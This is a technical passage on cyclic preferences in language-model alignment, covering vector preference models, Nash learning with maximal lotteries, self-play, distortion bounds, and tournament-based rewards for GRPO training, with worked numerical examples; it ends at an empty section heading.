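Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model avoids both problems by giving each answer a vector, which is a list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version each answer i has two numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and

log odds that i beats j = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the order of presentation cannot matter. The network runs once per answer, as a reward model does, and the rest is simple arithmetic. The vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0.405) and C = (−2.09, −0.201) reproduce the standard example:

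| Comparison | Calculation | Log odds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1 × 0.405 − 0 × 0 | 0.405 | 60% |
| B beats C | 0 × (−0.201) − 0.405 × (−2.09) | 0.847 | 70% |
| C beats A | (−2.09) × 0 − (−0.201) × 1 | 0.201 | 55% |

If each answer's vector is an arrow from the centre of a clock face, the formula multiplies the lengths of two arrows by the sine of the angle between them. An answer beats any other whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three answers whose arrows are a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle.

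The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every y equals 1, so the formula reduces to xᵢ − xⱼ, the difference between two scores. All the arrows then point into the upper half of the clock face, so they cannot form a loop around the centre.

Larger sets of answers may need longer vectors, for which the model adds up the results from several pairs of numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2k numbers can reproduce any set of results among 2k answers. In their experiments, the model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

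### Adding a score to the vector

Two numbers per answer are not enough when one answer beats all three members of a cycle. The three members' arrows would all have to lie within the half-turn ahead of the winner's arrow, and arrows within half a turn cannot form a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that four numbers are enough for some such cases, but that for any fixed vector length there is a cycle that cannot be represented together with an answer that beats all its members.

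Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary score:

log odds that i beats j = (scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ) + vector part.

The vector part cannot exceed a fixed size, so an answer with a high enough score beats every member of the cycle. All vectors have length one, and the network scales the vector part up or down for each prompt.

With one score and two vector numbers per answer, the hybrid can reproduce the standard example exactly. Scores of 0.07, 0.15 and −0.22 supply the score part from the Hodge decomposition, and three arrows a third of a turn apart add the cyclic part of 0.484 to each link. Without the scores, two-number vectors of a fixed length could not reproduce the example, because the log odds of B over C (0.85) are larger than the other two combined (0.61), and no arrangement of three equally long arrows can produce that.

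The trained model does not fully separate the ranking from the cycles. The vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained version they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Some of the ranking probably ended up in the vector part, so the size of the vector part is not a reliable measure of how cyclic the preferences are.

Huang and colleagues compared the models on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick out correct or better answers. The table gives average accuracy, using the better of two vector sizes for the General Preference Model and the hybrid:

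| Underlying language model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The hybrid's lead is about one percentage point, no larger than the effect of minor design choices. For example, removing the fixed vector length on Llama with the larger vectors raised the hybrid's average from 70.7% to 71.3%. Apart from the Ties prompts, the benchmark pairs one correct answer with three wrong ones, so there is no cycle at the top for the model to store. The gain may instead come from the model's extra flexibility.

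The clear wins are on artificial cycles, which researchers built from the ratings in UltraFeedback. Ratings on several qualities can produce a cycle if a different quality decides each pair. In one test, Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that beat the other three. Accuracy rose from 50% to a plateau at 75%, then towards 100%. A model that has found the best answer but is still guessing within the cycle should score about 75%, because it gets the three pairs with the best answer right and, on average, half of the other three. The hybrid got past the plateau sooner than the General Preference Model and finished with higher accuracy.

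These tests show that the vector models can store strong cycles when the training data contain them, but not whether human preference data contain enough strong cycles for this to matter. The cyclic part of Chatbot Arena votes is small, which suggests that the benefit may often be small too.

### Mixtures of several orders

A developer can also keep single scores but use several sets of them. In a mixture model, set k has a weight wₖ, and

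P(A beats B) = Σ wₖ × σ(score of A in set k − score of B in set k).

Each set has a consistent order, but the weighted average can form a cycle, as it does with Condorcet's three voters. The four groups of annotators in the standard example are a mixture of this kind.

Mixtures can represent fewer cycles than vectors can. In a mixture, the shares around a loop can add up to at most 2, so it cannot reproduce a cycle with 70% on every link. This limit is an advantage if disagreement is the only plausible cause of a cycle, because it prevents the model from fitting patterns that disagreement could not have produced.

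Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of orders often predicted language models' unseen choices better than a single set of scores. They measured the effective number of orders, which is 1 when one order has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. This number was 2.6 for people's choices in the moral dilemmas. On the same task, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though the fitting method became less reliable with five orders in tests on simulated data.

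Huang and colleagues' hybrid only predicts which answer wins. With a mixture, as Halpern and colleagues describe, a system can also respond to disagreement by showing several answers, matching the order to a user's stated preference, or picking an order at random each time. Picking at random would favour B in the first of the two populations described earlier and A in the second, and pairwise labels are not enough to distinguish these populations.

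### An equilibrium instead of a winner

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only the pairwise results. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a preference model predicts which answer people would prefer. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

For a single prompt with a fixed set of answers and no penalty on drift, the result is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns each answer a probability instead of choosing a winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, Germain Kreweras introduced the rule and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically.

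To find these probabilities in the standard example, let a, b and c be the chances that the policy gives A, B and C. An answer's margin over another is the share of judgments it wins minus the share it loses, so A leads B by 0.20, B leads C by 0.40 and C leads A by 0.10. Each answer's average margin against the policy is then:

- **A:** 0.20b − 0.10c
- **B:** 0.40c − 0.20a
- **C:** 0.10a − 0.40b

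At equilibrium none of these margins can be positive. Their average, weighted by a, b and c, is always zero because a policy cannot have an advantage over itself. Every answer the policy uses must therefore have a margin of zero.

The policy has to use all three answers. If it used only one, the answer that beats it would have a positive margin against the policy, and if it used only two, the stronger of them would. Setting all three margins to zero gives c = 2b and a = 2c. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the policy gives A 4/7 of the time (57%), B 1/7 (14%) and C 2/7 (29%).

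In any cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A's probability is proportional to B's margin over C (0.40), B's to C's margin over A (0.10), and C's to A's margin over B (0.20). B therefore has the lowest probability, although Bradley–Terry training ranks it first.

Each row below is a policy, and the entries show how often its answers win against a fixed rival:

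| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Always B | 40% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Always C | 55% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Each a third of the time | 48.3% | 46.7% | 55% | 46.7% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

B's big win over C lowers B's probability. The policy includes B only to offset C's advantage over A, and B beats C so easily that a small probability is enough. If B's share against C rose from 70% to 90%, B's probability would fall from 14% to 9%, while A's would rise to 73%. A bigger win never hurts a football team's goal difference, but here an answer becomes less common because more people prefer it to one of its rivals.

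If the three majorities in the cycle are equal, whatever their size, each answer gets a probability of one third, whereas Bradley–Terry training keeps the reference model's mixture of answers. The equal split is like drawing lots in sport, except that officials draw once and a language model draws again for each response.

### When the result is a mixture

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is exactly tied, the equilibrium is a single answer if and only if that answer beats every other by majority. Otherwise, the equilibrium mixes at least three answers.

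A cycle alone is therefore not enough to produce a mixture. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle with preference rates of 51%, 51% and 54%, but a fourth answer beats all three, at rates of 53%, 52% and 51%. The equilibrium policy always gives the fourth answer. This is like a round-robin in which one team beats everyone and the teams below it form a cycle.

The mixture that Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences does so only when there is no majority winner. If one answer beats every other with 51%, the 49% who disagree have no influence on the result. Their theorem that majority winners become rare as the number of answers grows assumes the Luce model discussed earlier, and the decline is slow for a small panel. With three labellers, the chance of a winner falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

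The equilibrium also gives no probability to answers that lose to every member of the cycle. In the earlier examples, adding answer D, E or F changed which of A, B and C had the most wins. D, E and F each lose to A, B and C, so adding them leaves A, B and C at 57%, 14% and 29% in the equilibrium.

Exact copies do little harm either, since copies of B would share B's 14%. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the result, however close they are to the original. The equilibrium can shift if even a small majority of annotators prefers one paraphrase to another.

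The number of labels per pair does not directly affect the equilibrium, as long as each pair has enough to estimate its share accurately. Uneven comparison schedules therefore no longer act as a hidden tiebreak. But if annotators never compare C with A, the preference model's prediction for that pair has to come from other data, and that prediction can determine the outcome.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends maximal lotteries for language models partly because they are the only rule that meets a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions. Allowing random choice therefore avoids the conclusion of Arrow's theorem without giving any one person control.

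### Training by self-play

Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt and solve for the equilibrium, so in practice the policy plays against itself. It writes several answers, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's other answers. Training then makes the stronger answers more likely. One version, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), uses the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × win rate against the current policy),

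where η sets the size of the step.

In the standard example, if the policy starts by giving A, B and C equally often, their win rates against it are 51.7%, 53.3% and 45%, counting a comparison with an identical answer as 50%. With η = 10, the first step changes their probabilities to 37%, 44% and 19%. B gains the most because this step favors answers with higher average win rates, as the Borda count does.

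Once B is common, A does better because it beats B. After three steps, A has 67%, B 29% and C 5%. C then starts to gain because it beats A, and the policy continues around the cycle. Proofs for such methods usually show that the average of all the policies along the way approaches the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. That average is awkward to use because it would mean keeping many versions of the language model.

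A penalty on drift helps with this. In Nash learning, both policies pay β times their distance from the reference model. The equilibrium is then unique and satisfies

probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(win rate against the policy / β).

This has the same form as the formula for a policy trained on scores, but the win rate depends on the policy itself. With a reference model that gives the three answers equally often, the results are:

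| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| No penalty | 57% | 14% | 29% |

As the penalty shrinks, Bradley–Terry training puts almost all the probability on B, while Nash learning keeps it spread across all three answers. These values of β can't be compared directly with the earlier ones for Bradley–Terry scores, because win rates and scores have different scales.

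Huang and colleagues combined self-play with their hybrid model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts judged by an AI model, the full method reached a win rate of 46.8%. Self-play reached 42.1% with the General Preference Model and 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry model.

The cyclic (vector) part probably did not cause this gain, because the full method gives it little weight early in training. In round t, the method multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the vector part by 1 − 1/√t, so the vector part's weight is zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third and last. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, this schedule scored 1.75 percentage points higher than giving both parts full weight throughout.

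### Average usefulness

Nash learning trains a policy to be hard to beat, but when people use a model, no opponent is choosing the answer most likely to beat the model's. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* argues that Nash learning is more pessimistic than reward-based training, and that this may not suit training language models.

One answer comes from Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user gets some utility between 0 and 1 from each answer, and that the chance of preferring x to y is

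σ(k × (utility of x − utility of y)),

where a higher k makes choices more consistent. A method's distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy may be only half as useful as the best one.

Some distortion is unavoidable because the labels of a mixed population do not reveal how strongly each person feels. If each user supplies one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

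(k / 2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ).

For k = 5, this bound is about 2.5. Nash learning achieves it when labels are plentiful. When k is large, Bradley–Terry training has a distortion of at least about k, roughly twice the bound.

The proof for Nash learning starts with one user, who gets utility u from the policy's answer and v from the best policy's answer. For k = 5, the policy's expected margin over the best policy is at most 2.5u − 0.987v. This bound replaces the curved σ function with straight lines, so it still holds when u and v are averages over all users. At equilibrium, the policy's average margin against any rival is at least zero, so 2.5u is at least 0.987v, and average utility is at least 39% of the best possible.

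The gap between the methods is larger when the policy must stay close to a reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, while the distortion of Bradley–Terry training can grow exponentially with k. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, losses this large occur only with the extreme mismatch described in the previous section.

Nash learning has a better worst case than the Borda count, but it can produce a lower average utility. Suppose each person in the first population behind the standard example gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their third. Always giving B yields an average of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the equilibrium. The equilibrium gives C twice as often as B, although 45% of these people rank C last and 40% rank B first. The Borda count is the better rule for average utility if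 preferences are about equally spaced, while Nash learning protects against populations where the spacing is uneven.

Both approaches give all users the same mixture of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups that the system can recognise, for instance from account settings. The method learns one policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to, and the groups can overlap. On people's ratings of four coffees, average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

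Personalisation could resolve a cycle caused by disagreement. If the system could tell which of the four rankings each user held, it could give them their favourite answer, and the majority cycle would no longer matter. But developers have to choose the groups in advance, and many disagreements do not correspond to anything in a user's account. Halpern and colleagues also note the concern that personalisation can reinforce the views people already hold.

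### Different answers to the same question

A policy that mixes answers may give different users different answers to the same question. Pásztor and colleagues argue that this is undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. If a user asks whether a rash needs a doctor, a weighted random choice between incompatible recommendations is hard to defend.

Language models already vary their responses, and choosing at random among three good poems harms nobody. The equilibrium also randomizes only when no answer has a majority over every rival. A developer could make the random choice once for each user and keep it, so each person would get consistent answers, though different people might get different ones. For questions with serious consequences, settling the cycle with a written principle seems better than choosing at random.

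Pásztor and colleagues propose a method that needs no random choice. A leader policy gives an answer, and a follower policy reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. The leader does best by picking the answer whose lowest preference rate against any other answer is highest. In the standard example this is A, which people prefer 45% of the time against C, its worst matchup. The lowest rates for B and C are 40% and 30%.

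The follower offers C in response to A, B in response to C, and A in response to B. A user who dislikes the first answer can ask again and see the whole cycle in three attempts. In experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters, the follower consistently beat policies trained with Bradley–Terry rewards and with Nash learning, while the leader performed about as well as the Nash policy. The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with. However, this method still breaks the cycle for any user who asks only once, because that user sees only A even though a majority prefers C to A.

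*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* also generates each answer from the last one. It moves from the current answer to a new one with probability

reference probability of the new answer × exp(preference for the new answer over the current one),

scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Repeating this step leads to a stable mixture, whatever the starting point.

When preferences are only slightly cyclic, this mixture is almost the same as the one from Nash learning. Even in the standard example, with the log odds as the preference and a uniform reference model, both methods give A 37% of the time, B 36% and C 27%. The methods differ when preferences are weighted much more heavily than the reference model. The chain then moves from A to C, from C to B and from B to A almost every time, so it spends a third of its time on each answer. Nash learning with the same log odds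 instead approaches 58% for A, 14% for B and 28% for C.

According to the paper, the chain helps users find an answer they like. In an even cycle, someone who keeps drawing from the Nash policy needs three attempts on average to get their favourite. Someone who follows the chain at its strongest setting needs one, two or three attempts with equal probability, an average of two. A system that only avoided repeating itself would also average two, so this example does not show that using preferences helps.

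### Noisy estimates

The equilibrium can change abruptly when a narrow majority flips. As C's majority over A shrinks from 55% towards 50%, the probabilities approach 67% for A, 33% for C and zero for B. Once A has the majority, it beats both B and C, so the policy always gives A. With 101 labels per pair, the cycle does not appear about one time in six, and the equilibrium is then a single answer.

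Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem fragile consensus. Their remedy lets the opponent choose its own answers and also change the preference data, within a limited budget. Changing a 55% share to 50% uses 0.005 of this budget, while changing 60% to 50% uses 0.020 and 70% to 50% uses 0.087. With a budget of 0.01, the opponent can erase C's majority over A but not the other two majorities. Training looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over all the data the opponent could choose.

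If the true preferences lie within the budget, the policy does at least as well as this worst result. Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on small artificial problems, film reviews and summaries. On the summaries, AI judges preferred its output to that of ordinary Nash learning in five of six set-ups. The exact problem is generally too hard to compute, so the method solves an approximation. Someone also has to choose the size of the budget.

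The ordinary penalty for drifting from the reference model already makes the trained model less sensitive to small changes in preferences. With β = 0.05 and a uniform reference model, lowering the share of comparisons C wins against A from 55% to 49% raises A's probability from 52% to 64%. Without the penalty, A's probability would jump from 57% to 100%. The penalty adds stability by pulling the trained model toward the reference model, so it is useful only if the reference model's own mixture of answers is reasonable.

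### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Nash learning is harder to run than training on fixed scores. Pásztor and colleagues note that each policy learns against an opponent that keeps changing, which can slow convergence. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* adds that methods whose latest policy reliably approaches the equilibrium usually need an extra penalty on the size of each step. Training then requires sampling from a blend of the reference model and the previous policy, which is difficult in practice.

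The paper also gives a reason to stop training early. When preferences are only slightly cyclic, the first round has approximately the same effect as reward-based training, the second adds most of the effect of the cyclic part, and later rounds change little. If most cycles are as weak as they appear to be in the Chatbot Arena votes, two rounds may be enough.

A developer can also leave the policy as it is and compute an equilibrium only when a user asks a question. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) modifies best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The modified method compares every pair of answers, solves for the equilibrium and draws the response from it. Ten answers require 45 comparisons, and solving for the equilibrium is a small calculation. If the sample contains a majority winner, an answer that beats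 all the others, the user always gets it. Otherwise, the method draws at random from the equilibrium.

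## Tournaments between sampled answers during training

Pairwise comparisons can also supply the reward while the policy trains. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, a judge compares them, and the standings become rewards. All the judges in this section are language models, so a cycle here reflects one model's judgments, which may not match what people prefer.

These tournaments usually feed a training algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close relative, which measures each answer only against the rest of its group:

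advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Equal rewards are common when a judge rates each answer separately. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains AI agents to use tools safely. A judge that rated attempts one at a time could only label each one appropriate or inappropriate, and a group whose attempts all got the same label gave no training signal. The researchers instead had the judge compare all six pairs among four attempts. Each attempt earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and its total became its reward.

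Finer scores don't fully solve the problem. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how scores bunch together as the policy improves, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9, until the judge's random variation is about as large as the real differences between answers. Dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation then magnifies the noise.

### ArenaRL's five formats

ArenaRL trains agents to plan trips and write research reports. Its judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, reads two attempts together, including their reasoning and tool use, and scores both. It then scores them again in the reverse order, and the attempt with the higher total wins. The researchers tried five ways of arranging the matches.

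The round-robin ranks each attempt by its share of matches won. The format that needs the fewest comparisons compares every attempt with one anchor, which the policy writes by choosing the most likely word at each step, and ranks the attempts by their scores. It never compares the other attempts directly with each other.

Seeded single elimination uses those anchor comparisons to seed the attempts. The first seed meets the last, the second meets the second-last, and so on, and each loser drops out. Attempts rank by the round they reached, and their average scores in earlier matches break ties. Double elimination uses the same ranking rules, but it starts from a random draw and eliminates an attempt only after its second loss. The Swiss system pairs attempts with equal records for three rounds, then ranks them by wins and by Buchholz score, which here is the total wins of an attempt's opponents.

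The table gives the results for groups of eight. The win rates show how often two AI judges preferred the trained agent's travel plan to a fixed plan from a leading closed model, leaving out ties:

| Format | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | about 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
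| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |

Single elimination nearly matched the round-robin with half the comparisons, so the researchers adopted it. The test had only 250 prompts, which gives a win rate near 32% a standard error of about three percentage points. The results show that every format helped, but single elimination's gap from the round-robin and its lead over double elimination are both within the noise. Double elimination also lacked the seeding, so its lower result may have little to do with the format.

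Increasing the group size helped more than choosing among the best formats. With sixteen attempts, seeded single elimination reached 41.8% with 30 comparisons, instead of the 120 a round-robin would need. Agents trained with GRPO on separate scores stayed at 16.4%, but the judge in that test was given only their final answers, while ArenaRL's judge was also given the reasoning. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges in the final evaluation, which favours an agent that has learned to match its preferences. People agreed with the AI evaluations 73.9% of the time, so those preferences probably don't explain all of the gains.

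### A cycle in each format

Suppose the judge always follows the majorities in the standard example, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a round-robin, each answer wins one of its two matches. If the win rate is the reward, all three answers get 0.5, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing, which is sensible when the answers are perfectly tied.

ArenaRL's extra step can spoil it. The method sorts the win rates into ranks, from 0 for the best answer to N − 1 for the worst of N answers, and sets

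reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1).

The paper gives no rule for equal win rates. If software left tied answers in the order the policy generated them, the three answers would get rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. These rewards have a standard deviation of 0.41, so the advantages would be +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as for three answers with a clear order.

Single elimination always creates such a signal. One of the three answers gets a bye, a free pass to the final. If A has the bye, B beats C in the first match and then loses to A. A never meets C, the only answer that beats it. B or C would also win if it had the bye, so the draw determines which answer the policy learns to write.

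The draw still matters if the judge is less consistent. Suppose each verdict is random, with the probabilities of the standard example:

| Answer with the bye | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.5% | 28% | 16.5% |
| B | 27% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| C | 27% | 28% | 45% |

Whichever answer gets the bye is the most likely winner. With a random draw, this advantage evens out over many groups, and B wins 37.5% of the time, A 36.5% and C 26%. With seeding, it doesn't even out, because the answers that do well against the anchor keep getting the easier path.

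Adding a fourth answer, E, that loses to all three shows what the other formats do. Suppose A meets E in the first round, while B meets C:

| Format | Order | Advantages for A, B, C, E |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin, using win rates | A, B and C level, then E | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Single elimination | A, B, C, E | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Double elimination | A, B, C, E | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
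| Swiss system, two rounds | A, B, C, E | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

In single elimination, C and E both lose in the first round, and C ranks higher if its average score is better. In the Swiss system, B and C have one win each, and B ranks higher because its opponents won three matches and C's opponents won one. In double elimination, a second chance doesn't help C, because it loses to B again before it can meet A. In all three formats, the easy first match works like a bye. If B or C had met E instead, that answer would have won.

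These formats save comparisons by leaving out matches, here the one between C and A. A knockout among n entrants has n − 1 matches, which is too few to form a loop, so the results will always look like a ranking even if the judge's preferences are cyclic.

The anchor format has the same limitation. The choice of anchor can decide which member of the cycle comes first, as the choice of a fixed baseline can in model evaluations. If E is the anchor, all three beat it and are ranked by their scores against it.

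In larger groups the bracket layout matters too. Suppose the top three seeds among eight answers form a cycle and beat all the others, which have a clear order among themselves. ArenaRL's published algorithm puts the first and third seeds in the same half, so they meet in the semi-final and the second seed wins the tournament whichever way the cycle runs. The usual sporting bracket pairs the second and third seeds in the semi-final, so the first seed would always win. A round-robin with win rates as rewards would give all three an advantage of +1.12.

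A cycle matters less when another answer beats all its members. In a group of four, a round-robin gives that best answer +1.73 and each member of the cycle −0.58. Single elimination also ranks the best answer first, but gives it only +1.34 and the runner-up +0.45. The runner-up is whichever member of the cycle had the luckier draw, so the policy learns to write it more often even though it would score the same as the other two in a round-robin.

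Round-robins don't resolve a lasting cycle either. An answer's win rate within its group estimates how often it beats the current policy's other answers, so the policy can move around the cycle, as it does in self-play, unless the penalty on drift prevents it. None of the tournament papers tests whether this happens.

### Fitted scores and repeated knockouts

*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tournaments for problems with checkable answers. When all eight attempts at a problem are correct, or all are wrong, the automatic check gives them equal rewards, so an AI judge compares their written reasoning. Cycles caused by noise are likely in these groups, since the attempts may be almost equally good.

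One version of the method plays a full round-robin. The other, called live, compares attempts as they finish. It compares each new attempt with the current best, median and worst, which takes at most 18 comparisons in total instead of 28. Because attempts are compared with different opponents, the researchers fit Bradley–Terry scores instead of using win rates. A penalty on large scores keeps them finite, and a final step rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

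Fitted scores correct for the strength of the opposition if a true order exists. In a cycle, the comparison schedule can decide the winner, as it can for a reward model. Suppose four finished attempts rank A, B, F, G, and then C arrives, which would beat all of them except B. If the software treats F as the median, C meets A, F and G and wins all three matches. The fitted order puts C first, then A, then B, although each of them would win three matches in a full round-robin. Attempts that take longer to write tend to arrive later, so an answer's length can affect which matches take place.

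On six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the live version averaged 53.9 and the full round-robin 53.5, compared with 46.3 for training on the automatic check alone. The 0.4-point gap between the live version and the full round-robin is too small to show which is better. A version that used a tournament for every group, even when the check could separate the attempts, scored 51.6. These results are better evidence than ArenaRL's that tournament rewards can help, because the benchmarks have checkable answers and the scores don't depend on an AI judge.

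Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, run several knockouts among the same eight research reports. In the simplest version, each knockout has a new random draw, every win earns one point, and the total over all the knockouts becomes the reward after rescaling. An AI judge also scored the trained models on a benchmark of research tasks:

| Reward | Comparisons per prompt | Score after first pass through the data | Score after second pass |
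|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin win rate | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Eight knockouts | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that repeated knockouts give better results than a full round-robin with less computation. Three knockouts did take less training time, 68 hours compared with 89 for the round-robin, but the evidence for better results is weaker. Three knockouts were the best choice after the first pass and the worst after the second. Four scored six points lower than three after the first pass and seven points higher after the second, for no obvious reason. Differences of this size may be mostly chance.

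Repeating the draw makes the scores within a cycle depend less on luck. In the group of four with the weak answer E, the cycle member drawn against E in the first round earns two points, the one it beats in the final earns one, and the third earns none. Over many knockouts the totals even out. But with three knockouts, A, B and C finish level only 22% of the time, and with four or eight they never do, because neither number is a multiple of three. GRPO then amplifies any remaining difference.

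Other methods make fewer comparisons or give some matches more weight. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits each group into random pairs, so every answer has only one opponent. If answers form a cycle, whether each one wins depends on which opponent it gets. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) offers a choice between comparing all pairs and comparing every answer with a single pivot. Using a pivot has the same effect on a cycle as ArenaRL's anchor.

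*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the successor to ArenaRL, keeps the seeded knockout. The judge also picks out the steps that won each match, and training rewards those steps more if the match came in a later round, on the grounds that later opponents are stronger. In a cycle, however, an answer can reach the final because it avoided the one opponent that beats it, and the method would still give its winning steps extra credit.

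### Verdicts that depend on the order

An AI judge can also create cycles by favouring whichever answer it reads first. If it always picked the first answer and saw each pair once in a random order, every verdict would be a coin flip and a quarter of triples would be cyclic. Reasoning Arena and *Learning When to Act or Refuse* both judge each pair once in a random order. The random order keeps the bias from favouring any one answer on average, but the bias still adds noise to the results within each group.

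De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue about moral dilemmas, with the same model acting as the judge. Each tournament had eight arguments, which form 28 pairs, and the model judged every pair in both orders, for a total of 56 judgments. If reversing the order changed the verdict, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers then fit the Rao–Kupper model, which allows for ties, to score each argument.

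This rule can break a cycle if one of the judge's verdicts depends on the order in which it sees the answers. If the judge consistently prefers A to B and B to C, but its choice between C and A changes with the order, the third match becomes a tie. With half a point for a tie, A has 1.5 points, B has 1 and C has 0.5. Kemeny's rule also picks the ranking A, B, C for the standard example. Close comparisons are more likely to become ties. On pairs of human-written arguments, the small judge's verdict changed with the order in 35.1% of pairs where people's ratings were closest and 22.7% where they were furthest apart. The rule doesn't break a cycle if all three verdicts hold in both orders.

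De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also avoid dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences in score stay small. If a judge repeated each comparison in the standard example many times, the win rates would approach 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C. GRPO would turn these into advantages of +0.46, +0.93 and −1.39, and would give the same advantages if the differences were twice as large.

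Training made the judge less reliable. Its verdict changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. The same model's choices on ambiguous moral questions became more stable, and reversing the options changed 6.6% of them, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Stable verdicts are therefore not necessarily better, and a judge that shares the policy's weights needs checking throughout training.

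### Round-robins against direct scoring

More comparisons don't guarantee a better choice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had AI judges pick the best of four answers, either by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs. Recovery measures how much of the possible improvement over a random pick the judge achieves, so 0% is no better than chance and 100% is a perfect choice every time:

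| Judge | Prompts | Direct scoring | Full round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The round-robin did worse with both judges and used more than twice as much text. The samples are small, however, and a larger test of pairs gave the opposite result. When GPT-5 chose between only two answers, comparing them with each other instead of using direct scoring raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% over 7,000 pairs, partly because direct scoring often produced ties. Pairs with one deliberately bad answer raised both figures.

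Cycles could explain part of the difference between choosing from two answers and choosing from four. Two answers can't form a cycle, but with four, a judge that guessed would leave two or more sharing first place half the time. If no match is tied, a shared first place always means there is a cycle. The audit reports recovery and cost but not how often answers shared first place, so this explanation is untested.

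The audit also covers only selection, whereas training uses the whole ranking. In training, comparisons have generally done better than separate scores. Reasoning Arena's round-robin averaged 53.5, against 51.3 when the judge scored each attempt in the same kinds of group. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the round-robin beat every method based on separate scores after the first pass, but the best of those methods had caught up by the second (50.71 to 50.57).

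### How often these judges produce cycles

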